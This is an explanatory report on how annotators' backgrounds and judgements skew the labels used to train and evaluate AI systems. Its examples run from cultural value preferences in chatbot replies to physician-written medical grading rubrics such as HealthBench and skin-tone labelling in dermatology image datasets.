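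People in all five countries were spread across the whole range. When 21 chatbots answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies fell on the secular, self-expressive side, where only 41% of the human scores fell. The human spread is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each person's score on a contrast came from about seven choices, and chance alone would scatter people with identical values. The main analysis also left out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, so satisfaction with the standard style did not count. The chatbots' one-sidedness is still clear, because in 60–80% of cases, four replies from the same model included no traditional reply, or no survival-oriented one.

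As a remedy, the researchers proposed asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". With this prompt, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%. The models had evidently learned about these outlooks from their training text but rarely expressed them by default.

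To test whether this improved training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o always choose the reply closer to a given value. Models trained on these choices barely changed when the sets of replies were ordinary. When the sets were more varied, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that varied replies make such preferences learnable, but GPT-4o chose far more consistently than any person would, so the results are weaker evidence of how well a model would learn from people's mixed choices.

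The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Sixty-six percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement as well as the most popular choice. People sometimes confuse the annotators with the 15,000 people in the survey.

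Chatbots' advice is similarly uniform. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team. When human raters were evenly divided, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. The magnifying effect of preference training could explain why each model's own answers were so consistent, but the researchers did not test causes, and they had told the models to commit to one option.

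### Native speakers' judgements

*CARE* focuses on cultural knowledge, where an outsider can be plainly wrong. One of its questions is whether 40 yuan is a suitable gift in a red envelope. A Chinese speaker would know that "four" sounds like the word for death, but an annotator who doesn't know this might approve a reply saying that any amount is fine.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and about 31,700 replies, which native speakers rated from 1 to 10 for cultural suitability. The researchers used the best and worst reply to each question to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o then graded the trained models' answers to other questions.

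The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 on Chinese culture, where its average score rose from 3.78 to 4.88. Gemma 2 rose from 6.49 to 6.90 on the same questions, whereas training it on a general preference dataset translated from English lowered its score to 6.38. Mistral hardly improved on Chinese culture (3.53 to 3.61) and got worse on questions about specific foods, places and other cultural items.

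Guo and colleagues infer that preference training helps only if a model has already learned something about a culture from its training text. That would support the view that annotators can't fill every gap in web text. But Llama started only slightly ahead of Mistral and gained far more, so a low starting score is a poor predictor of what a model can learn.

The experiment also can't show how much the annotators' background mattered, because the general dataset differed in topic and used AI-generated preferences, and nobody asked outsiders to rate the *CARE* replies for comparison. Just two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers did most of the work. A second set of native speakers agreed with them closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92), partly because the researchers had avoided highly controversial topics such as the niqab. Two people can't represent the range of Arab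 opinion on such divisive topics, though they may be enough to explain a proverb.

### Similar averages and unstable answers

Not every study finds that groups differ. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, human raters' average choices were much the same across nationality, age and gender. The 550 raters were mostly from the United States and Britain, and ten of them judged each of 2,262 dilemmas. Americans and English people both chose the more empathetic option 42% of the time, for example, while women did so 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gap between sizeable groups was also for empathy, with people under 35 choosing the more empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41–42% in the older age groups.

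This suggests that a demographic imbalance does not always skew the labels. But as with the safety ratings, averages over hundreds of items can hide differences on a few. The study reports no comparison by race, and the United States and Britain are culturally close. Its dilemmas also concerned personal conduct rather than religion or politics, where larger differences seem more likely.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded preferences may not be preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no settled opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later.

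The team looked for such answers in PRISM. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings in PRISM lack a real preference behind them.

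PRISM's format may also make people's preferences look less stable than they are. Participants saw no numbers on the slider, and the replies shown alongside could change from one conversation to the next. The same greeting might score higher next to three poor replies than next to three good ones. A reward model learns from which reply participants preferred within each set, and that preference can stay stable even when the scores change.

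In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. Less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

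Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable answers push labels in one direction. But part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because an annotator who scores nearly every dangerous request close to 100 can hardly give two of them scores 15 points apart. Strict annotators will therefore tend to look consistent, and filtering by consistency could remove lenient people along with careless ones. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

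They also found that demographics explained almost none of the inconsistency, which makes it closer to label noise than to label bias between groups, as defined earlier. But noise does more damage to estimates for a small group, because there are fewer answers to average. Consistency checks also miss an important kind of cultural difference. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. They are in effect answering different questions, but each can be consistent, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

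### Three roles for an annotator

Whether any of these skews counts as bias depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. In the *extension* role, annotators apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they help the developer find out facts about the world or about what a community thinks. In the *authority* role, they decide on behalf of the wider population how the chatbot should behave, and the developer has a reason to comply even without being persuaded.

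Coyne works out who should label the data in each role and how to check the labels. The definitions of bias in the last column follow from that account.

| Role | Who should annotate | How to check the labels | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own answers | A consistent departure from the developer's view |
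| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | See whether independent annotators agree | Errors that consistently favour or harm one group |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement, since the community may be divided | A consistent gap between the labels and the community's actual views |
| Authority | A random or representative sample whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect | Don't expect agreement | Unfair selection, or a procedure that denies some people a proper say |

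Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a loss, and most annotators prefer a secular reply to a religious one. Whether the labels are biased depends on the annotators' role. If they are meant to apply the developer's judgment, the labels are unbiased as long as the developer would also have chosen the secular reply, even if most users would not. If they are meant to report what users want, the labels are biased when the annotators are less religious than the users. If the annotators have the authority to decide which reply is better, their choice can't be checked against a separate right answer, so any complaint has to be about who was included or how their votes were counted.

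InstructGPT's small range of nationalities was not necessarily a fault by the first standard, but it plainly was by the third if OpenAI meant its annotators to represent the product's future users. The native speakers in *CARE* mostly supply evidence about facts and customs, so a few knowledgeable people may be enough. PRISM's census-matched samples could provide the other kind of evidence or serve as an authority. But Coyne argues that a representative sample has authority only if the developer also agrees to be guided by it, and no company had promised PRISM's participants that.

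The annotators' role also affects which repairs make sense. Removing inconsistent annotators is reasonable when their answers are treated as evidence, because answers that change at random provide little information. It is harder to justify when the annotators have authority, because people don't lose their vote for changing their minds. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the recorded choices can reveal how annotators' biases differ from one another, but not how large their shared bias is. If everyone prefers replies in formal English, the data can't show whether formal English is better or all the annotators are prejudiced in its favour. Somebody has to decide which it is, and under the authority model it isn't obvious that the developer should overrule the annotators.

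Coyne notes that majority voting is easiest to defend under the authority model when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one can win on another. Fitting a reward model to pooled choices doesn't guarantee this. The same 15% of annotators could be outvoted on religion, family and manners, and the developer couldn't tell from a dataset that doesn't record who made each choice. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For instance, a developer might ask specialists whether a reply is accurate and a representative panel whether its tone is acceptable, instead of asking one group of contractors which reply is better.

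## Doctors and patients grading medical chatbots

A medical chatbot's reply may be false, or true for most people but wrong for the person asking, or correct but useless because the patient can't afford the treatment. Developers mostly ask doctors to judge replies, and sometimes add specialists in health inequality or members of the public. Developers usually use the resulting labels to test a finished chatbot, although they could also train on them.

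### Rubrics for finding bias

Google's first evaluation of Med-PaLM 2, its language model for medical questions, used six lay raters, all in India and none with a medical background, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). The doctors used a 12-item scoring guide in which only one item concerned bias.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) looks at bias in much more detail, with a rubric that lists six forms. An answer may be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, use stereotypes, ignore causes outside a patient's control, accept a prejudiced premise, or make some people less likely to get care or information. For example, an answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth leaves out men.

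Raters used this list in three tasks. In the first, they rated one answer as having no bias, minor bias or significant bias. In the second, they compared two answers to the same question and chose the more biased one or called a tie. The third task used pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as the patient's race or location. Raters first decided whether the ideal answers should differ. A patient's race should not change how kidney function is calculated, but the country a feverish patient is in may change the most likely diagnosis.

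The team also released EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers, with 4,619 examples in all. One question describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath while the oxygen monitor steadily shows 98%. A good answer would mention that these monitors can read too high on dark skin.

### What each group reported

The study collected 17,099 ratings from 282 people. Eleven were physicians and nine were health-equity experts, all working in the United States, Britain or India. Five of the nine experts also had medical training. The other 262 were members of the American public, recruited to match the population by age, race and ethnicity.

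Physicians and equity experts reported bias at similar rates in answers to the EquityMedQA questions (14.1% and 12.6%). The equity experts reported bias in only 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions.

Only one set of questions, a mix of 140 ordinary and 100 provocative ones, was rated by all three groups, and their ratings differed widely. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the study, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024).

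| Group | Individual ratings reporting bias | Answers biased by majority vote | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Health-equity experts | 22% | 8.0% | 0.12 |
| Members of the public | 43% | 21.0% | 0.02 |

Majority voting hides most of the reported bias. Raters chose between three options, so two raters who both saw bias but disagreed about its severity may not have counted as a majority.

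The last column matters more, because it shows that every group's agreement was close to chance. Two physicians gave the same yes-or-no verdict about 87% of the time, but they rarely reported bias, and when they did, they seldom flagged the same answers. The public's figure is also low because each person rated only three answers, so differences in how strict people were look like disagreement about the answers.

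Some lay raters may have recognised problems from their own lives, while others may have called an answer biased because it was vague or unhelpful. Pfohl and colleagues mention both broader perspectives and a tendency to report bias out of caution. The ratings therefore don't establish that the public found biases that doctors had missed.

The professional rates are also uncertain because two people supplied about a third of the study's ratings: a physician who rated 3,006 items and an equity expert who rated 2,783. If either was unusually strict or lenient, that could shift their whole group's figure. This might help explain why the equity experts reported far more bias than physicians on the mixed questions but slightly less on EquityMedQA.

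Among the public, reports of bias varied most by age. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of ratings, compared with 22% among those aged 65 or over. Black participants reported it in 59% of ratings and White participants in 37%. That gap was statistically significant after adjustment for age and gender, but the analysis treated the 99 ratings from Black participants as independent when they came from only 33 people. An analysis that accounted for this might find the gap inconclusive. Men and women differed little (44% and 41%). The researchers had no information on the race or gender of the physicians and equity experts, so they could not make the same comparison for them.

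### Errors that both groups of experts missed

The raters also judged answers to nine questions from an earlier study of racial myths in medicine, and some of these answers were plainly wrong. In one, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked that answer as biased.

Most raters also accepted answers that recommended outdated formulas for estimating kidney function. These formulas raise the estimate for Black patients, which can make damaged kidneys look healthier. The newer, recommended formulas do not use race.

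A more varied panel might still have missed these errors, because finding them depends on knowing the relevant research. The pace of work probably also made errors easier to miss. Physicians and equity experts typically spent just over a minute on each item, while members of the public spent about 13 minutes on three items. Pfohl and colleagues suggest fatigue as one possible reason their method missed problems.

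### How HealthBench turns physicians' opinions into a score

In HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians write down in advance what a good reply should contain, and an AI model then checks each reply against their criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians took part, from 60 countries and 26 specialties. That is fewer than five per country on average, so many of the countries may have had only one or two.

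Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for a reply is

(points for all the criteria it meets) / (the most points it could have earned).

Harmful statements carry negative points, so a dangerous reply can score below zero. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and limits the average to between 0 and 1.

Physicians also checked a sample of the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Given that 77% of all verdicts were "met", this gives a kappa of roughly 0.4, which is much better than the agreement about bias in Google's study but still modest. The AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

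Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the details of each case for the rest. Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore produce more consistent labels.

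Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare physicians by country, gender or race, but they found that individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation. That share would have been larger if physicians in some countries were much stricter overall. National differences on particular subjects could still exist, because the analysis would count them among the details of each case.

Borgohain and Mariathas quote OpenAI as attributing the disagreement to ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style, among other causes. OpenAI's explanation does not list regional medical practice, but the company did give "global health" its own category, with 1,098 of the 5,000 conversations.

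High agreement among physicians would not show that the grading is free of regional bias. Physicians from any country can agree that a reply does not mention American insurance, but whether it should depends on where the patient lives.

### The price of a coil in Mumbai

In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai, on 244 of HealthBench's questions about sexual and reproductive health. It scored consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly.

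One user asked Myna Bolo what it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted, whether she would have to pay for it herself, and what the side effects were. It replied that government hospitals fit coils free, that private doctors' fees vary, and that a copper coil costs about 150 to 300 rupees at a pharmacy. It also covered side effects and when to seek care. The reply lost marks on HealthBench because it did not mention American insurance or give a price range in US dollars.

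Suppose, to simplify, that the rubric gave 5 points each for insurance, the dollar price, side effects and when to seek care. Myna Bolo's reply would score 10/20, or 0.5. A reply written for an American could score 1.0, and a specialist in the United States might reasonably call it correct. But a patient in Mumbai would learn nothing from it about the free service and might decide she couldn't afford a coil.

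The same thing happened with a question about which fish are safe in pregnancy. Myna Bolo recommended rohu, katla and pomfret, which are low in mercury and easy to buy in India. The criteria required lists of fish sold mainly in the American market.

HealthBench's approach can reasonably be defended. The users in these conversations had not said where they lived, and Myna Bolo serves one community while HealthBench tests general-purpose chatbots. A general chatbot should perhaps ask for the user's country or cover several. For a question about the law on breastfeeding in public, the criteria required answers to mention differences between countries, but also to mention American law specifically, which is hard to justify for a worldwide service.

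Some of Myna Bolo's low scores may have been deserved. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day, couldn't sleep and wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. HealthBench required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs need a prescription in India, so the chatbot should not recommend them. But a chatbot can mention effective treatment without prescribing it, and that information would help a woman in Mumbai as well.

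The study's examples show that HealthBench can penalise good local advice, but not how often, because the study doesn't report how many of the 244 scores were unfair. Its two reviewers were co-authors, and some of their colleagues worked for the charity that built the chatbot.

### Japan, Kenya and a newer test

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, tried to measure the mismatch for Japan. They used an AI model to sort HealthBench's conversations and criteria by whether they suited Japanese medicine. The model classified 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria.

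The second figure sounds worse than it is. The counts for criteria add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, so the AI model apparently rated each conversation's criteria as a set. One foreign hotline number could be enough to put a whole set among the 61% that needed changes or didn't fit at all. No Japanese doctor checked the model's sorting.

Some of the examples are convincing. GPT-4.1 advised a Japanese user with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans, and lost credit for not naming foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Hisada and colleagues are less convincing when they call a criterion about unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, dangerous in Japan because the drug needs a prescription there. The United States also requires a prescription, so the criterion may be questionable in both countries.

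GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on Japanese translations of the conversations (0.446) than on the originals (0.479), and part of that drop may come from the translation or the AI grader. In a different test, *HealMed* (2026), an AI grader gave Thai answers scores close to those of medical experts, but it scored Chinese and especially Japanese answers lower than the experts did. Each comparison covered only 45 answers. Even if physicians write fair criteria, an AI grader may apply them more harshly in some languages.

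*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a broader criticism by Mutisya and colleagues, a group of Kenyan authors. They argue that HealthBench relies too heavily on expert opinion, neglects tropical diseases and makes Western assumptions about care. They propose basing its criteria on clinical guidelines instead, including Kenyan and South African ones, but have not tested the idea.

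OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test, reports that at least three physicians judged every example. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, used an AI model and manual checks to compare the test's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about medicine, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one.

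That is reassuring about the physicians' knowledge, but guidelines differ between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. American doctors estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about 10 variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than 50. A criterion that exactly follows one country's guideline can therefore be wrong for a patient in another.

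### Comparing doctors across countries

Few studies compare how doctors in different countries grade the same answers. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) had 52 physicians rank replies to patients' questions from an online forum. Each question had one reply from GPT-4, one from Meta AI and one from a verified doctor. On average, physicians in every region ranked the human doctor's reply last. GPT-4's average rank, where 1 is best, was almost the same among physicians in Africa (1.59) and North America (1.55).

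This is only weak evidence that doctors everywhere want the same things. The researchers recruited through professional networks and ran no statistical tests of the regional differences. The results for "Europe" and "the Americas" each came from one physician. A ranking also doesn't show whether all three replies ignored local prices or drug supplies. The researchers recorded physicians' sex but did not compare men's and women's rankings.

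Medical professionals seem to disagree about whether chatbots should answer medical questions consistently across languages or adapt to culture. Bui and colleagues surveyed 170 of them, and 57% of those in the United States supported adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Anthropologists in all three countries favoured adaptation. When the researchers had AI models answer as medical professionals from these countries, the models' answers exaggerated support for consistency and did not reproduce the national differences, so they could not have replaced the survey.

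### From ratings to a trained chatbot

None of these studies trained a medical chatbot on one group's ratings and measured how its answers changed, so they don't show whether the choice of graders affects how a chatbot later treats patients. Pfohl and colleagues mention training on experts' ratings only as a future possibility.

Training a medical chatbot on HealthBench's criteria could plausibly make it favour American-style answers. Ali and colleagues found that training general chatbots on different groups' ratings changed their replies by a few percentage points. Developers could also end up favouring American-style answers without training on the criteria, if they use HealthBench scores to choose between versions of a medical chatbot.

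To test this directly, researchers could repeat that experiment with ratings from physicians in, say, the United States and India, and have both groups grade the new answers blind. This would still not show whether either chatbot improved anyone's health.

### When expertise should outweigh diversity

A question about a drug dose has a right answer that doesn't depend on patients' opinions, so medical knowledge should decide how a chatbot's reply is graded. In one HealthBench conversation, a user with sickle cell anaemia who couldn't see a doctor asked about painkillers. A Japanese model suggested paracetamol and ibuprofen but gave no doses and did not list emergency signs such as chest pain or fever. Its reply scored −0.222, a judgement that is equally sound in Japan and the United States.

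Patients are poorly placed to judge accuracy. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians rated doctors' answers about inflammatory bowel disease as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Patients also found the doctors' answers more empathetic, though physicians saw no difference. On empathy, the patients' ratings should count for more, because the answers were written for them.

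One expert is rarely enough to grade a chatbot, because specialists and other clinicians can judge its answers differently. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, specialists in children's lungs found the chatbot's answers about coughs more dangerous than general paediatricians did. Specialists are not always stricter, however. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, bowel-disease specialists gave higher scores than other clinicians.

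In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated chatbot answers but agreed so little that a single rating had a reliability of 0.11 out of a possible 1. Averaging all five ratings raised it to 0.38. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 33 clinicians per answer. Checking a dose against a guideline costs less and is more dependable than using clinicians' ratings.

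Questions about cost, drug supplies and the law also have right answers, but those answers depend on the place. A cardiologist in Boston may judge a dose well without knowing what a Mumbai pharmacy charges. A panel with many nationalities therefore helps with these questions only if each one goes to a grader who knows the local health system.

Tone and trust depend most on the patient. When a user asked the chatbot Myna Bolo about a late period, it suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The reply earned no credit on HealthBench because the criterion was to explicitly recommend a test if the user was sexually active. Dey and colleagues argue that the softer wording suits women who live where premarital sex is taboo. Both versions give nearly the same medical advice, so women from that community are better judges of the wording than a foreign doctor.

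In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) divided the rating between clinicians and other raters, much as Coyne later recommended. They collected 15,275 medical questions and answers from 16 countries and recruited 379 people to rate answers by AI models and humans. The 58 clinicians judged whether answers were correct, complete, potentially harmful and suited to the local setting. The 321 other raters judged relevance, helpfulness and local fit, and the researchers told them not to rate correctness. These raters preferred the AI models' answers to the clinicians', but their preference reflects how the answers came across and doesn't measure accuracy.

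If a developer pooled the two kinds of rating into one score, a reassuring tone could make up for a wrong dose.

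## Skin disease images and skin tone

A photograph of a rash or mole can have labels for the diagnosis, the patient's skin tone, and visible signs such as redness or scaling. Developers train diagnostic systems on the diagnoses and sometimes on the signs. They use skin-tone labels mainly to test whether a system works as well on dark skin as on light, so errors in those labels can hide a skew in the diagnosis and sign labels.

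### Diagnosis by photograph and by biopsy

The cheapest way to label a diagnosis is visual consensus, in which dermatologists look at a photograph and developers combine their opinions. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this method for SCIN, a collection of 10,408 images from internet users in the United States. One to three dermatologists listed the possible diagnoses for each submission. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), which tests AI models against these labels, explains how the lists become one label. Each dermatologist's leading diagnosis gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Adding up the weights and scaling them to a total of 1 gives the label.

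If one dermatologist lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists psoriasis, eczema and ringworm, then eczema and psoriasis each get 1.5 points and ringworm gets 0.33. The label is therefore 45% eczema, 45% psoriasis and 10% ringworm. This keeps the doctors' uncertainty, but nobody has examined the patient. Most submissions also had only one reviewer. Three dermatologists given ten facts about the patient could suggest a diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 59% for a single dermatologist given none.

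A biopsy is a much firmer basis for diagnosing skin cancer. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) used biopsies to check both AI systems and dermatologists. Its dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), contains 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The researchers grouped patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest). They matched 207 images of types V and VI with 208 of types I and II as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date. Without matching, a system might do worse on dark skin only because those patients had rarer diseases.

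The researchers tested three systems that classify lesions as benign or malignant. The table gives each system's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| System | AUC in original tests | AUC on all DDI images | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Cancers caught, types I–II | Cancers caught, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
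| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | few | few |

Skin tone accounts for only part of the fall. DDI includes uncommon diseases that were rare or absent in the systems' training data. Its benign images are also unusually hard to classify, because doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless. When uncommon diseases were left out, ModelDerm's AUC rose to 0.74 and was no longer lower on dark skin. The other two systems still performed worse on dark skin.

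Three dermatologists with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience then judged the same photographs without seeing the biopsy results. They recognised 72% of the cancers in light skin and 59% of those in dark skin. For common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. If a developer had used these judgements as training labels, they would have been biased in the sense defined at the start, with a false negative rate for cancer of 28% in light skin and 41% in dark skin.

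The reported p value for the 13-point gap, 0.0000088, looks wrong, because there were only 49 cancers in light skin and 48 in dark. Even if each dermatologist's verdict is counted separately, as though three opinions of one lesion were independent, the p value is about 0.02. The evidence for common diseases is more believable, with a larger gap and a p value of 0.0096. Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about how well dermatologists in general diagnose disease in dark skin. In a clinic, the doctors in the study could also have touched the lesion, asked about its history and ordered a biopsy.

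### Doctors diagnosing rashes

A much larger experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), tested doctors on rashes and other diseases that look inflamed. Groh, Badri and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. Each doctor saw single photographs from a set of 364 images of 46 diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The main analysis covered the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images.

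Dermatologists included the right disease among their three guesses 38% of the time, compared with 19% for primary-care doctors. Across all participants, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for skin types V and VI than for types I to IV. The gap is less certain for dermatologists alone. Their leading diagnosis was right 5 points less often on dark skin, but when all three guesses counted, the 3-point gap was not statistically significant.

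The gap between light and dark skin also varied widely by disease. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was 18 to 20 percentage points less accurate on dark skin for eczema, Lyme disease and a rash called pityriasis rosea. The Lyme rash, a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, may look brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. When all three guesses counted, dermatologists did better on dark skin for only one of the eight main diseases, lichen planus. Its textbook colour is violet, which is more common on dark skin. Doctors may therefore recognise a disease best on the skin tone where it looks the way they were taught. According to MDedge's *Despite An AI Assist, Imaging Study Shows Disparities*, 67% of the primary-care doctors and 33% of the dermatologists said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin of colour.

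These doctors did much the same task as annotators who label images by visual consensus, though they were not labelling a training set. Pooling opinions helps correct individual mistakes. The dermatologists' most common leading diagnosis was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a single dermatologist's. But pooling can't fix a mistake that most of them share, such as not recognising a purple rash as Lyme disease.

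Biopsies don't fully solve the problem either. When asked which patients they would send for a biopsy, dermatologists chose fewer dark-skinned than light-skinned patients with cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer that can look like a rash. They chose more dark-skinned than light-skinned patients with eczema and pityriasis rosea, which are not dangerous. A dataset of cases biopsied this way would lack some of the lymphomas in dark skin.

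### Too few images or wrong labels

AI systems could do worse on dark skin because those images are labelled less accurately or because the training data contain too few of them. The evidence for scarcity is stronger. The HAM 10000 system's AUC was 0.15 lower on dark skin, even though every cancer in its training images had been confirmed by biopsy. Wrong labels can't easily explain that gap, and most of the training patients were white.

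In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images covering 114 skin conditions. A model trained only on its images of skin types I and II named the right condition for 15.9% of type III images, 14.2% of type IV, 10.1% of type V and 9.0% of type VI. For a model trained only on types V and VI, accuracy fell from 12.9% on type IV to 4.4% on type I. Both models did best on skin types closest to those in their training images. Poor labels for dark skin would not produce this pattern on their own, though a different mix of diseases in each group could contribute to it.

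Daneshjou and colleagues then trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on DDI images. Afterwards, DeepDerm had an AUC of 0.72 on types I and II and 0.74 on types V and VI, and HAM 10000 had 0.74 and 0.77. Both did better than the dermatologists on dark skin. The result shows that the gap can be closed, at least on photographs from one university's clinics. It doesn't show which fault caused the gap, because the new images were more varied and also had biopsy labels. A cleaner test would be to train the same system twice on the same photographs, once with the dermatologists' verdicts and once with the biopsy results. Daneshjou and colleagues cite a similar study of melanoma by Hekler and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on visual consensus did significantly worse than one trained on biopsies. But that study compared overall accuracy, not accuracy by skin tone.

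More varied image collections are appearing. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites PASSION, with images from sub-Saharan Africa, and DermaCon-IN, from India. Daneshjou's group has followed DDI with DDI-2. According to Stanford University, the original had no photographs of Asian patients. But *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy still tended to be higher on lighter skin. Ceccon and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays suggested that new images help only if their labels are right.

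### Labelling skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale

All these comparisons depend on sorting patients by skin tone, usually on a scale designed for another purpose. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale in the 1970s to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet treatment, and it took account of hair, eyes and past sunburn. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that it began with four types, and that types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. An annotator who assigns a type from a photograph is guessing from colour how the skin would react to sunlight. In SCIN, the types contributors gave themselves differed from the dermatologists' estimates for many images.

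The images in Fitzpatrick17k came from two online atlases, which supplied the diagnoses. Scale AI's annotators, who were not dermatologists, added the skin types. Two to five people labelled each image, depending on how well they agreed and how accurate each had been before. To measure that accuracy, Groh and colleagues had a dermatologist label 312 images. The annotators matched the dermatologist exactly on about a third and came within one type on about 78%. Accuracy was lowest for types III and IV, at 25–26%. Only 13 of the 312 images were type VI, so the 59% accuracy for that type is a rough figure.

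The finished dataset had 7,755 images of skin types I and II but only 2,168 of types V and VI, and 25 of the 114 conditions had no type VI images. None of the diagnoses is known to have been confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist who checked 504 images thought 69% clearly showed the stated disease and 3.4% had the wrong label. Most of the rest were uncertain.

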